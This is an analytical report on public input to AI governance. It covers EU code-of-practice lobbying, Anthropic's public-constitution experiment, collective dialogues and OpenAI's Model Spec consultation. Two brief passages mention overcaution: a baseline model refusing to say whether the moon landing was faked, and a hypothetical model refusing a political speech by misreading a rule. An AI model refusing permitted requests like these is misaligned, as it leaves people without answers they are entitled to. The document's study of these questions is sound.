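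Companies that develop the models also had separate workshops with the drafters. The first took place on 23 October, three weeks before the first draft came out. According to the European Commission's *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024), the chairs might base their questions on the companies' own submissions to the consultation. A developer could therefore make a point in writing and then discuss it with the drafters. Other participants were due to discuss the text in working groups from 18 November, after the first draft was out.

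| Channel | Who could use it | When | Contact with the drafters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open consultation | Anyone with relevant expertise | Before the first draft | In writing (427 submissions) |
| Surveys on the drafts | Plenary participants and observers | After each draft | In writing (354 submissions on the first draft, 336 on the second) |
| Working groups | Plenary participants | After each draft | Large online meetings |
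| Developer workshops | Invited companies | Before the first draft and in later rounds | Direct discussion |
| AI Board | EU member states | Throughout | Meetings with the chairs |

Both commenters and drafters had little time. The drafters released the second draft on 19 December 2024 and asked for comments by 15 January, a period that included Christmas. They allowed 19 days in March for comments on the third. They had taken only five weeks to produce the second draft after the first, and admitted that they had concentrated on clarifications and details because they had so little time.

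Even so, written feedback changed the text. In the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2024), the drafters explain many of their changes in short notes. The first draft would have required a company's safety report to match the material the company had used internally to decide whether to release a model. Some respondents objected that this was onerous and might lead legal departments to restrict research on risks. The drafters removed the requirement and asked for the company's reasoning instead. The note doesn't identify the respondents, but a developer would be likely to make this objection.

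### Complaints about access

*Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, is the fullest account of the private side of the process. It draws on interviews with insiders and leaked lobbying papers. Fifteen American companies made up nearly half of the reported list of invitees to the developer workshops. About 350 other organisations had to rely on the plenary and working groups, where participants submitted questions in advance through an online tool and voted for the ones they liked. They could not unmute themselves or post comments during the meetings.

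Google, by contrast, complained in a private meeting with the Commission in January 2025 that other participants heavily outweighed developers. Developers were outnumbered, with a little over 30 of them to about 350 other organisations. But these numbers are a poor measure of influence, because developers could talk to the drafters directly while the other organisations had to compete for ten questions.

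Civil society groups had long asked for a workshop of their own and got one only after the third draft. A participant from the rights group Article 19 recalled organisers telling them that only minor changes were still possible. The developers' privileges may have continued even later. Nemitz and Oueslati wrote in June 2025 that the Commission had given a few leading American companies special access as the process neared its end (*How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*).

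There was also a dispute about who sorted the submissions. The European Commission's *Have Your Say on Trustworthy General-Purpose AI* assigned this task to the chairs and vice-chairs, but Corporate Europe Observatory's sources said that outside consultants also reviewed or summarised written input. One of the firms, Wavestone, had helped Microsoft promote its AI assistant in France, and another belonged to a partner of several large AI developers. A professor of public management told the investigators that such ties don't automatically create a conflict of interest, though he thought they could be a political problem. *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) reported that campaign groups were taking the matter to the European Ombudsman. There is no evidence that the consultants slanted a summary, but respondents would have had little chance of noticing if they had.

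### How discrimination came off the list

The most contested part of the code was the list of "systemic risks" that developers would have to assess for their most advanced models. The second draft listed five: cyber attacks, weapons such as chemical and biological ones, harmful manipulation, loss of human oversight, and large-scale illegal discrimination. It put privacy violations, environmental damage and other harms on a weaker list of additional risks to consider.

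Corporate Europe Observatory obtained papers in which Google and Microsoft asked EU member states, in identical wording, for discrimination to be moved to the weaker list. The drafters made this change in the third draft, published in March 2025. Under that draft, developers would have to examine discrimination only if they could reasonably foresee it and it was specific to a model's "high-impact capabilities".

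According to a summary by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the drafters' own reason was that developers can't know all the ways others will use a general-purpose model, so the businesses that build applications on it should be responsible if those applications violate people's rights. This is hard to reconcile with the drafters' warning in the second draft that one model could pass discriminatory patterns on to many applications, which was an argument for checking the model itself.

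But there is also a respectable legal argument for the change. Under the AI Act, a systemic risk has to be specific to the high-impact capabilities of advanced models, and a much simpler program can also discriminate against people on a large scale. The drafters had included this condition among their criteria in the second draft, before the companies could respond to it. They may have later decided that discrimination didn't meet it.

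Political pressure is another possible explanation. In February 2025 the EU's technology commissioner promised that the code would not create extra burdens, and the American vice-president warned that European regulation could kill AI. Euronews (2025) reported that the US government also wrote to the Commission to oppose the code. Corporate Europe Observatory dates press reports of that letter to late April, so the letter is unlikely to explain a change in a March draft, but it could have discouraged the drafters from reversing the change.

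The final version of the general-purpose AI code of practice, from July 2025, still left fundamental rights off the mandatory list of systemic risks. However, it required developers to draw up their own list of other risks that might be systemic, taking account of a broad set of factors. Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's negotiators on the AI Act, said in IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice* that members of parliament had secured important provisions on fundamental rights and copyright, and that developers had "obtained important concessions".

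The outcome on discrimination clearly matches what the companies asked for in the leaked papers, and officials could have acted on that request. It is still uncertain which channel, if any, mattered. The papers went to governments, which met the drafters through the AI Board, but the companies could have made the same request in the survey and in their workshops. An outsider would need the survey answers, the workshop minutes and the governments' comments to tell these channels apart.

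### Why officials met the companies separately

The Commission defended the workshops by saying that the code was mainly addressed to developers. They would have to carry out its measures, and they know things about their models that the drafters can't learn from anyone else. Wei and colleagues likewise call industry participation essential, partly because it gives regulators technical expertise. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain saw the arrangement as a possible compromise, since the AI Act didn't oblige the Commission to include civil society.

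This is a convincing reason to meet developers, but it applies to some questions more than others. A developer may be the only one who knows whether it can measure discrimination in a model before release. But people wrongly refused benefits by automated systems have at least as much to say about whether discrimination is serious enough to belong on the mandatory list. The need for technical information also doesn't justify not telling others what was discussed. The AI Office had promised to share summary minutes of the workshops with all participants, but Corporate Europe Observatory's sources said it did not.

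Access did not give developers control over the code, either. They had to accept some duties they disliked, and Meta was still calling the second draft "regulatory overreach" after two rounds of workshops had been planned. Their greatest advantage may have been that they could refuse to sign. A civil society representative told the investigators that a code without the large developers would be a joke, so the drafters would give those developers enough to get their signatures. If that is right, inviting campaigners to every workshop would have made the process fairer but done little to equalise influence, because campaigners could not put pressure on the drafters by refusing to sign.

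### The limits of interviews and leaks

A leaked paper can show what a company asked for and how it worded the request. The identical wording in the Google and Microsoft papers is good evidence that the companies coordinated or copied from the same source. But a paper doesn't show that the drafters read it, let alone that it changed their minds.

Leaks also rarely include every request a company made. Corporate Europe Observatory describes demands on discrimination and copyright that largely succeeded, but a reader can't tell how many others failed. If a company asked for 30 changes and got three, its lobbying looks much weaker than if it asked for three and got them all. Campaign groups have little reason to publicise the failures, and companies seldom announce them.

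Interviews can reveal motives and meetings that no document records, but the answers depend on whom researchers ask. Wei and colleagues contacted nobody then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. Their only interviewees from government were a current and a former congressional staffer, so they heard from no agency official whose job includes reading public comments. Such an official might have ranked comments higher. In the European investigation, many of the sources were civil society participants who felt shut out, and the Commission didn't answer the investigators' questions before publication. These participants could describe their own meetings, but not the workshops they couldn't attend.

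### When outsiders were heard earlier

A finding that an open consultation had no effect may miss influence through these private channels. If developers persuaded the drafters in October 2024 to leave something out of the code, comparing the drafts won't show it. An expert at a European think tank told Wei and colleagues that the stage before a proposal exists may be the most important because it determines what the law looks like. Companies may similarly have reached American officials before the White House asked for comments on its AI Action Plan.

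People can also gain early influence through international soft law. When choosing systemic risks for the second draft, the drafters considered whether major international documents recognised them, and named the G7's Hiroshima code, work by the OECD and the interim report of the UN's advisory body on AI. Anyone who influenced how that report treated risks did so before the UN body's open call.

Outsiders who don't represent companies can also be heard early. Civil society observers attended the Council of Europe's first AI committee before governments excluded them from drafting the treaty, and outside experts wrote the EU code. Outsiders can therefore shape a decision considerably even when the consultation on it changes nothing.

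This does little to help people who have only the open call. A developer whose submission fails may have made its case in a workshop, but an illustrator has probably had no other chance to be heard. Studies that report one success rate for all respondents combine these two groups. Researchers could separate them by checking respondents against public registers of meetings, although the registers would not include the private dinners that some of the American experts described.

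## Experiments in public input to model specifications

Companies that develop AI models can write their model specifications without consulting anyone, but Anthropic and OpenAI have experimented with asking the public. They recruited participants instead of waiting for volunteers, and they could put the results into practice themselves. A developer can also train one model on rules the public chose and another on its own rules, then compare the two. This comparison comes closer than anything in the earlier sections to showing a decision with and without public input, because a government can't run a country under two versions of a law at once.

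### From opinions to rules

Most of these experiments follow a similar sequence. The organisers choose a population to represent and recruit a sample that resembles it, usually through a survey company. They explain the purpose of the exercise and sometimes teach participants about the subject. Participants then write short statements about how an AI model should behave and vote on each other's statements. There can be hundreds of statements, too many for one person to vote on, so the software shows each participant a selection.

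Next, the organisers look for statements that have support among people who otherwise disagree, and turn these into rules. Finally, they test the rules, for example by training a model on them, asking a new sample of people whether they approve of them, or comparing the participants' preferences with the developer's existing text.

### A majority that one group rejects

Finding statements with broad support takes more than counting votes. Suppose 1,000 people vote on three statements, and their votes on other questions divide them into groups of 700 and 300.

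| Statement | Agree, larger group | Agree, smaller group | Agree overall | Product of the two shares | Lower of the two shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 20% | 69% | 0.18 | 20% |
| B | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0.49 | 70% |
| C | 88% | 84% | 87% | 0.74 | 84% |

A simple majority vote would adopt all three statements. A and B have almost the same overall support, although only one in five members of the smaller group agrees with A.

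Polis, an open-source platform for online discussions, has a measure that tells them apart. It multiplies the share of each group that agrees:

group-aware consensus = share agreeing in group 1 × share agreeing in group 2 × …

The result lies between 0 and 1, and it is close to 1 only if nearly everyone in every group agrees. In the Anthropic experiment described below, the cut-off was 0.723, which only statement C would pass. Another method, taking the lowest share in any group, also ranks A last and C first.

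Neither measure depends on group size. If the smaller group had 50 members instead of 300, it could still keep statement A out of the rules. This protects minorities, but it also lets a very small group block a rule that nearly everyone else wants. With the product, a given threshold is also harder to reach when there are more groups. A statement that is equally popular in every group needs 85% support to reach 0.723 when there are two groups, and 90% when there are three.

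How the organisers define the groups also matters. Polis groups people who vote alike, so disabled people, for example, have no separate protection if they are spread across the voting groups. Organisers can use demographic groups instead, but then they may overlook a minority who share an opinion. If the same quarter of every age group, religion and political party opposes every rule, each rule still has 75% support in every group.

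### How Anthropic's public constitution came about

Anthropic trains its models partly with a method called Constitutional AI. A model compares pairs of possible answers using principles from a written constitution, and its choices serve as feedback for training, so different principles lead to different feedback. In 2023 Anthropic worked with the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a non-profit, to see what would happen if members of the public supplied the principles. CIP had already created a series of "Alignment Assemblies" to work out how society could help shape AI.

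In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,002 American adults to match the population by age, gender, income and region. The survey company's tools didn't let them match by race. They admitted only people who had discussed generative AI with friends or family in the past month and had read news about it in the past four months, because pilots without this filter had produced poor data.

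Because of the filter, the participants probably resembled Americans who follow AI news more than Americans in general. The researchers didn't expect it to bias the sample much, since 58% of Americans knew of ChatGPT by then. But the filter required people to have recently both read and talked about the technology, which is a much stricter requirement than having heard of a product.

Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) records that the website invited participants to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" They had to vote on at least 30 statements before adding their own, which reduced duplicates and nonsense. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, about 38 votes per participant.

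The researchers removed duplicates and any statements that were offensive, irrelevant or incomprehensible, leaving only 275. They judged "The AI should report illegal activity" irrelevant because a constitution can't give a model the means to contact the police. This is a sensible reason to leave the statement out of the training, but whether AI models should report crimes is also a policy question, and a developer might want to know what the public thinks about it.

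The votes produced two opinion groups, and Huang and colleagues selected statements by group-aware consensus. They counted 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's own constitution, so they took the highest-scoring public statements until they had the same number of ideas. They then merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions, so "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". The finished public constitution has 75 principles.

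Chance will have affected which statements were selected, even with 1,002 participants, because each of the 275 statements received at most 139 votes on average. If two groups each cast 70 votes on a statement and 85% of each group agreed, its score would be right at the cut-off of 0.723, with a margin of error of about 0.10 in either direction. The median score was 0.70, just below the cut-off, so another sample of the same size would probably have led to a somewhat different selection.

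### Half the same ideas

About half of the concepts in the public constitution also appear in Anthropic's own. The figure is rough because researchers had to judge whether similar rules matched, such as a rule against sexual harassment and a broader one against harassing content.

Some of the overlap may come from the researchers themselves. They started the voting with 21 statements of their own, seven of them based on Anthropic's constitution, to show participants what a suitable statement looked like. They thought these examples were unlikely to have made a material difference, since participants added many more statements and only the earliest voters were especially likely to see the examples. However, nine of the 21 appear in the public constitution, either almost unchanged or merged with similar statements. Five of those nine were based on Anthropic's constitution, including the rule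 against endorsing "torture, slavery, or cruelty". Participants voted for these ideas but might not have proposed them.

The public constitution puts more weight than Anthropic's on objectivity and on being accessible to people with disabilities. More than half of its principles encourage good behaviour, while Anthropic's text focuses more on preventing bad behaviour.

Most contested ideas did not make it into the final text. The researchers had deliberately included controversial examples, such as putting marginalised communities first, protecting free speech even when it is offensive, and placing individual liberty above collective welfare. None of these appears in the final text, though it does tell the model to choose the response that is "most acceptable", "more convenient" or "most worthwhile". A rule that rewards agreement across groups will favour statements too vague to object to.

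Huang and colleagues are more optimistic about the level of agreement. They measured how divisive a statement was as 1 minus the gap between the share of people who agreed and the share who disagreed. The median was 0.25, the score a statement gets if 85% agree and 10% disagree. They suggest that public participation could help to overcome partisan divides.

This seems too hopeful, because people can agree that a chatbot should be unbiased and still disagree about whether a particular answer is biased. The researchers acknowledge this kind of disagreement. They also left the model to decide what to do when principles conflict. Under the public constitution, the model should be as helpful as possible and cause the least harm, but a developer mostly needs guidance on requests where it can't do both.

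### Testing the public's model

Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's, using the same data, number of training steps and random seeds for both. The table summarises the main results.

| Test | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge and language (MMLU) | 72.3% correct | 72.4% correct |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% correct | 85.2% correct |
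| Helpfulness rating from people | 6 (±9.1) | 8 (±9.2) |
| Harmlessness rating from people | 0 (±8.9) | 22 (±8.9) |
| Social bias (BBQ) | Lower on all nine dimensions | Higher on all nine dimensions |
| Similarity to Americans' political opinions (OpinionQA) | 2 to 3 points lower for every group | 2 to 3 points higher for every group |

The public model improved most clearly on social bias. The BBQ test uses questions that can't be answered from the information given, to see whether a model answers with a stereotype. The public model was less biased on all nine dimensions, including age, religion and nationality, with a comparatively large reduction for disability. That fits the public constitution's emphasis on accessibility. Its many principles about sticking to facts may also have helped, because they would discourage a model from guessing about people.

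People's ratings were less favourable. The researchers call the two models equivalent in harmlessness, but they also report that the 22-point difference was just large enough to be statistically significant. On their rating scale, this means people would prefer Anthropic's version about 53% of the time, a small difference that most users wouldn't notice. The score is called harmlessness in the paper's text but harmfulness in its table, so it isn't entirely certain which model did better.

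The model trained on Americans' principles reflected Americans' opinions less well than the other model did. The researchers think this is because it declined to give an opinion more often. Participants had voted for an impartial assistant, which need not share their views. Both models reflected liberal opinions better than conservative ones, and the public constitution didn't measurably change that.

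The public model was more willing to answer questions about factual controversies. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained at length why scientists accept that the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer. Two of the researchers wrote the prompts to bring out differences between the constitutions, so such examples show that the models can differ but not how often they do.

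By the strict definition of influence, this is better evidence than any comparison of drafts. The researchers changed the constitution, held everything else constant and got a model that behaved differently. They trained only one model on each constitution, so it is unclear how much the scores would vary if they repeated the training. They also had no direct test of whether either model followed its principles, the most relevant thing to measure.

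But they built these models for research, and nothing in the design committed Anthropic to using the public's rules in its products. When it released Claude 3 in March 2024, Anthropic said it had added one principle from this research, on respect for disability rights, to Claude's constitution.

Transferring principles in this way may now be harder. Mowshowitz's (2026) commentary *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* contrasts OpenAI's rules with the emphasis on character and virtue in Anthropic's current constitution. A developer can easily add a one-line principle to a list, but a vote on short statements gives much less guidance on how to describe a good character. When Anthropic published the new constitution in January 2026, it reported asking outside experts and earlier Claude models for feedback.

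### Policies from repeated dialogues

OpenAI began by paying outside teams to develop ways for the public to help decide how AI should behave. In 2023 its Democratic Inputs programme awarded ten grants of $100,000 for these experiments. Some of the people involved also worked on Anthropic's experiment. OpenAI's *Shaping artificial intelligence through collective intelligence* describes a 2023 talk by Saffron Huang and Divya Siddarth, the founders of the Collective Intelligence Project, who ran the public input for Anthropic.

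*Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (Konya, Schirch and colleagues, 2023) describes one project in the programme that drafted whole policies. The project asked Americans how AI assistants should handle medical advice, vaccine information, and wars and conflicts, running the process once for each subject.

The process relied on what the researchers call a collective dialogue. Participants receive information about the issue. A moderator then asks everyone an open question, and they type their answers and vote on a sample of other people's. Software estimates how each participant would have voted on the answers they didn't see. In a live dialogue, people then see how many others agreed with them, and the moderator can follow up on an unexpected disagreement. Organisers can also let people take part at different times, which is easier to arrange but loses both features.

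Each policy went through five stages:

1. A sample of 200 to 300 people discussed the issue and gave their views.
2. The software picked out the answers with the most support across demographic groups, and GPT-4 turned these into possible clauses. The organisers chose which clauses to use.
3. Experts corrected mistakes, clarified the wording and pointed out cases the draft had missed.
4. A second dialogue gave people a chance to criticise the draft, and the organisers revised it.
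5. A larger sample voted on each clause and on the policy as a whole.

Each run took two weeks, cost about $10,000 and involved more than 1,500 people, who wrote around 5,000 answers and cast nearly 100,000 votes. Konya and colleagues write that a citizens' assembly can take months to organise and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. The runs were faster and cheaper mostly because they replaced long discussions with short written exchanges, so participants may not have thought about the issue as deeply.

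Between 75% and 81% of the final samples supported the policies. When the researchers divided people by demographic group, including political party, support in the least supportive group was still 70% to 75%.

The vaccine dialogue shows why producing a policy takes more than voting. The researchers asked 273 people what an AI assistant should do when medical experts disagree or people widely dispute the facts. The table gives three of the answers and, for each, the lowest support among the age, religion and gender groups that the researchers show.

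| Answer | Overall agreement | Lowest agreement in any group shown |
|---|---|---|
| Give people all the available information and refer them to the CDC, the US public health agency | 55% | 46% (under 34) |
| Rely heavily on trusted sources such as the CDC and the World Health Organization | 55% | 49% (not religious) |
| Avoid the topic and leave it to professionals | 55% | 51% (women) |

An assistant can't both avoid the topic and give people all the information about it. But each answer had 55% support, so by these estimates at least 10% of participants agreed with both. A rule based on the least supportive group would also rank avoiding the topic above the other two answers, although all three are equally popular overall. Other answers may have scored higher, so we can't infer from this what went into the policy, but it does show that somebody has to decide which popular answers belong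 together. In this process GPT-4 and the organisers made that decision, and the public could object afterwards.

The final vote is a strength of the method because it tests whether the drafters understood people correctly. But it shows only that people accept the policy, not that they prefer it to one a company might write alone. Many reasonable policies would probably get 75% support from people who had just read about the careful process behind them.

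The researchers also had GPT-4 compare the clauses with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. It found no conflicts, but classified only 13% to 27% of the pairs of clauses and rights as consistent and the rest as neutral. Most clauses on how to answer a question about vaccines have little to do with most human rights, so the absence of conflicts isn't very reassuring.

Konya and colleagues present their work as a proof of concept for AI companies and governments. As with Anthropic's experiment, no one had promised to adopt the result. It is also uncertain how often governments adopt what citizens' assemblies recommend, even though the assemblies usually have an official sponsor.

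### OpenAI compares people with its own rules

OpenAI later used public input on its own specification, the Model Spec. It published *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) in February of that year, alongside early results from pilot studies with about 1,000 people. In August, it reported a larger effort in *Collective alignment* (2025).

About 1,000 people in 19 countries took part. A third lived in the United States, and others in countries including Mexico, South Africa, India and Kenya. Participants had to read English but could explain their choices in their own language. OpenAI acknowledges that the English requirement, among other requirements, made the sample less representative.

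Each participant reviewed between 5 and 20 requests on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained their rankings. They didn't read or discuss the Model Spec itself. People who have never thought about chatbot policy can still rank four answers, and their rankings reveal more than their agreement with a general principle such as fairness would. However, OpenAI chose the requests, so participants had little chance to raise an issue that its staff hadn't thought of.

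OpenAI then had a language model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. People agreed with this ranking about 80% of the time. OpenAI's reference to "pairwise preferences" suggests that it compared the answers in pairs. If so, each request gave six comparisons, and people and the model agreed on nearly five of them on average, compared with three for random rankings.

The 80% figure does not show that the public supports 80% of the Model Spec. GPT-5 Thinking, the model that did the ranking, had already learned from data on human preferences, and OpenAI accepts that this probably influenced how it interpreted the rules. It might therefore agree with people quite often without seeing the Model Spec. If it agreed with them 75% of the time without the document, the Model Spec would account for only five of the 80 percentage points. Running the model without the Model Spec would be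 a simple way to measure this.

People largely agreed with OpenAI's rules on fairness, objectivity and honesty about uncertainty. They disagreed mostly about what the models should be willing to say, especially on politics, sexual or graphic material, and pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. This breakdown is more useful than the average level of agreement because it shows where OpenAI's rules differ from what people want.

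### From disagreements to proposed changes

OpenAI tried two ways of turning the disagreements into changes to the Model Spec. In one, a language model looked for patterns in the disagreements, suggested new wording, and kept the suggestions that brought the ranking model's rankings closer to the participants'. This method can handle large amounts of data, but its suggestions depend on how the ranking model interprets the Model Spec, so a different model might lead to different changes.

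In the other method, a researcher read participants' choices and then proposed changes, and a language model checked whether participants' explanations supported those changes. The researcher noticed that people would want the AI to recognise an indirect sign of suicidal intent, a preference the automated method had missed. OpenAI expects this approach to become impractical as the number of participants grows. Canada's industry ministry turned to machine sorting for much the same reason.

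OpenAI staff then reviewed the proposals, considering safety policy, changes already under way and practical constraints as well as public preferences. OpenAI also said it would be less likely to accept changes to rules higher in the Model Spec's order of authority. It didn't ask participants whether the final proposals reflected what they meant, a step that Konya and colleagues had included.

A consultancy's summary of the exercise, OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), matches LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) in its account of three decisions.

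| What many participants wanted | OpenAI's decision in August 2025 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Political content for a general audience, regardless of the topic or politician | Adopted as a clarification | It fitted OpenAI's existing principles |
| More political content tailored to particular people or groups | Not adopted | Risk of targeting individuals on a large scale |
| Erotica for consenting adults | Deferred | Safeguards needed more research and development |

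The adopted change was modest. The earlier text had allowed "general persuasive political content" that didn't manipulate people by exploiting their individual or group characteristics. The new text defined this as content for "an unspecified or broad audience" and added that the rule applied to any subject. OpenAI defines a clarification as a change that makes the existing meaning of its principles clearer. Requests for clarification also did best in Shapiro's study of US rulemaking.

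A clarification can still matter to users. If a model had been refusing to write a speech criticising a particular senator because it misinterpreted the rule, the new sentence could change its answers. The exercise plausibly led to the revision, since OpenAI published the data, identified the disagreement and attributed the revision to it. But OpenAI clarified its wording where people already agreed with its principles, and made no immediate change where they wanted it to go further.

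OpenAI had good reason to be cautious about tailored political content. One persuasive message to one voter may be harmless, but millions, each written for a different person, could distort an election. Participants weren't asked to consider this risk, and OpenAI had decided to show them only individual answers. If a company doesn't give participants the information it later uses to overrule them, their preferences will look uninformed. Explaining the risk before asking for their views would have been fairer, and OpenAI would have learned whether they still disagreed.

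### What happened to the deferred change

OpenAI reversed its decision on erotica twice within seven months. In October 2025, it announced that it would allow erotica for adults, less than two months after deferring that change. The announcement drew criticism, and OpenAI's chief executive defended it (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn't the 'moral police of the world'*). At that point, participants who had asked for erotica could say that the decision matched their request.

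There is little reason to think the participants caused OpenAI's plan to allow erotica. According to OwnYourAI's summary, they wanted what OpenAI had already intended. OpenAI also had a commercial motive, since Axios' *What OpenAI's erotica retreat really means* (2026) notes reports at the time that people were spending less time on ChatGPT. By March 2026 OpenAI was retreating from the plan because it had technical problems, including difficulty removing references to incest and bestiality, and wanted to concentrate on business customers. Neither reason suggests that the public had changed its mind or that OpenAI had consulted it again.

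The episode also supports one of OpenAI's own warnings about the method, that survey participants judged erotica without weighing it against children's safety or the risk of emotional dependence on a chatbot. They had compared answers on a screen, while the critics in October were reacting to a product for hundreds of millions of users. Asking people about the whole product, including its risks, might have better prepared OpenAI for the criticism.

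### The Model Spec after October 2026

In its August 2025 report, OpenAI promised to include the adopted changes in the next release of the Model Spec. It has since rewritten much of the document. The version of 29 October 2026 groups the rules under five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI said the new structure reflects its aim for models to understand human values and apply them in unfamiliar situations.

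Mowshowitz compared the new text with the old one and found them similar in philosophy and in practice, with essentially the same order of authority and no change to the strictest prohibitions. It would therefore be surprising if OpenAI had reversed its position on political content for a general audience. But he also found many small edits, so the clarifying sentence may have been removed. Even if it was, OpenAI may have kept the policy and worded it differently.

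Some of the other changes were larger. OpenAI removed two sections that told its models to love humanity and to be curious, as part of what it described as retiring style guidance. Mowshowitz objected that these aren't matters of style. OpenAI also lowered the status of a rule about controlling the side effects of a model's actions, so that users can override it. The changelog entry Mowshowitz quotes states the new status but gives no reason. Outsiders can therefore follow how the text changes, but it is harder for them to tell which changes came from the public.

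OpenAI still intends to consult people. *Our approach to the Model Spec* says the company is investing in methods like collective alignment "to help keep humanity in control" of how AI behaves. The 2025 exercise was far too limited to achieve that, because participants could only rank answers that OpenAI had selected, and OpenAI decided which of their preferences to act on. In October 2026, the company again said that it writes the Model Spec and sets its boundaries.

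A developer that wanted to give the public more control could make a limited promise before the consultation. For example, it could promise to adopt any proposal on a particular subject that reached 75% support in every group, unless it published a specific safety reason for refusing. Participants would then know what their votes could change, and outsiders could check whether the developer had kept its word.

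## Open consultation and deliberation compared

OpenAI's 2025 exercise differed from an ordinary open consultation in that the company both recruited the participants and wrote the final text. If the public seems to have more effect on a model specification than on a UN summary, either difference could explain it.

The table compares that exercise with the UN's 2026 call on its Global Dialogue, Canada's 2025 call on its AI strategy, and the French Citizens' Convention for Climate. The French convention was not about AI, but researchers have tracked its recommendations much more closely than those of panels on AI.

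| | UN call | Canadian call | French convention | OpenAI exercise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Anyone (1,532 submissions) | Anyone (over 11,300 people) | 150 people chosen by lot | About 1,000 recruits in 19 countries |
| Who sets the question | States, through seven themes | The industry ministry, in 26 questions | The president, who set a target for cutting emissions | OpenAI, which chose the requests |
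| What participants learn first | Nothing required | Nothing required | Seven sessions, with experts | Nothing about the Model Spec |
| How answers are combined | A tally and a co-chairs' summary | Language models sort them into themes | Members draft and vote on 149 measures | A language model and staff look for disagreements with the Model Spec |
| Can outsiders trace a point to the text? | Submissions are public, but nothing links them to the summary | Answers are public, but nothing links them to the strategy | Yes, measure by measure | Yes, for the few decisions OpenAI explained |
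| Must the organiser reply? | No | No, though it published a summary | No legal duty, but a presidential promise | No, though it published some reasons |
| Who decides | States | The government | President, ministers and parliament | OpenAI |
| Cost | No new money from the UN's regular budget | Staff time and software | €6.7 million | Recruitment and staff time |

OpenAI's exercise recruited a sample, as a mini-public does, but the participants didn't deliberate, so the result is closer to an opinion survey. Members of the French Citizens' Convention on Climate spent weekends from October 2019 to June 2020 hearing experts and arguing with each other. They also had the most freedom, since they could propose almost anything that would help cut emissions by 40% by 2030, including a ban on domestic flights where a train could make the trip within four hours.

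An assembly's proposals are also easier to trace, because it produces a list of measures that anyone can check against later laws. An open call produces thousands of differently worded points that someone has to sort first. That is probably one reason researchers can give adoption rates for the French convention but not for the UN's call.

The convention cost about €45,000 per member. Assemblies can cost much less: Carnegie Endowment (2020) put the French budget at nearly ten times that of a British climate assembly held at the same time. The American dialogues that produced draft policies for AI assistants cost less than $7 per participant. An open call looks cheap partly because respondents are unpaid. If each of the 1,532 UN submissions took half a day to write, respondents gave the UN about three years of one person's work. The Dialogue also had little to spend. Camelli and de Mooij (2026)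 note in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* that it relies on voluntary contributions and existing staff.

### What happened to the 149 French measures

President Macron set up the convention after the Yellow Vest protests, which began over a carbon tax. He promised that its proposals would go "without filter" to parliament, to a referendum or straight into force. According to *The promises and disappointments of the French Citizens' Convention for Climate* (Courant, 2021), he later gave himself the right to reject some of them, including a tax on dividends and a lower motorway speed limit. The IEA's *Citizen's Climate Convention in France* records that he still committed to 146 of the 149 measures.

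In June 2021, Courant compared the measures with the government's climate bill and executive decisions. The campaign group European Alternatives counted only the measures it considered effectively implemented. Averchenkova, Koehl and Smith (2025) looked at the longer-term results in *Policy Impact of the French Citizens' Convention for the Climate*.

| Count | What it measures | Adopted intact | Adopted in modified form |
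|---|---|---|---|
| IEA | The president's commitments | 146 of 149 (98%) | Not separated |
| European Alternatives | Effective implementation around the 2021 law | 15 (about 10%) | Not counted |
| Courant | The 2021 bill and executive decisions | 10% | 37% |
| Averchenkova and colleagues | Implementation by the time of their 2025 study | 20% | 51% |

People can cite these counts to call the convention either a success or a failure. If the last two counts both cover all 149 measures, the number the government rejected or did not carry out fell from about 79 to about 43. Some of that fall may be real, because governments can adopt an idea years after first leaving it out. The rest may come from how researchers classify measures that the government changed.

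If the convention asks for compulsory renovation of draughty homes and the government offers a grant instead, one researcher could call this a modified version of the measure and another could call it a rejection, because compulsion was essential to it. Such cases may be common, because Averchenkova and colleagues found that the government favoured recommendations based on incentives over those based on regulation. Most of the disagreement is therefore about the 51%.

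Counting measures also gives each one the same weight, so a government could adopt 71% of them and still miss most of the emission cuts. Courant notes that the 2021 bill left out the boldest measures, such as a tax on heavy cars and a ban on advertising polluting products. European Alternatives adds that the members meant their measures to work as a package.

Even if the government adopted a recommendation unchanged, it might have done so without the convention. But Averchenkova and colleagues found that a number of the recommendations had not been part of the established political debate before the convention began. If the government later adopted any of these, the convention is a likely source, so such cases are better evidence of influence than the overall percentages. They also found that more detailed recommendations did better, and the members had lawyers to help with the wording.

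DW reported that several of the convention's members were disappointed before the bill reached parliament. At their last session, in February 2021, the members rated the government 3 out of 10. The convention did well compared with what most respondents to an open call can expect, but the president had promised its members much more.

### Is France typical?

Other national climate assemblies seem to have achieved less. CAST's *Using citizens' assemblies to shape climate policy* (2025), a briefing based on a review of 25 academic publications, concludes that few have had a clear effect on policy. Governments often have no procedure for considering assemblies' recommendations, and politicians tend to see assemblies as a challenge to their role, although those who take part in one view them more favourably. CAST also warns that effects can take years to appear, so it may be too early to judge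 some of these assemblies.

Ireland is the usual counterexample. Bürgerrat's *Catching the deliberative wave* (2020), a campaign group's summary of an OECD survey of 289 deliberative processes, cites the Irish assemblies that preceded referendums on same-sex marriage and abortion. Voters made the final decision in both cases, so a government that disliked the result could not quietly weaken it. The referendums may explain Ireland's success as much as the assemblies do.

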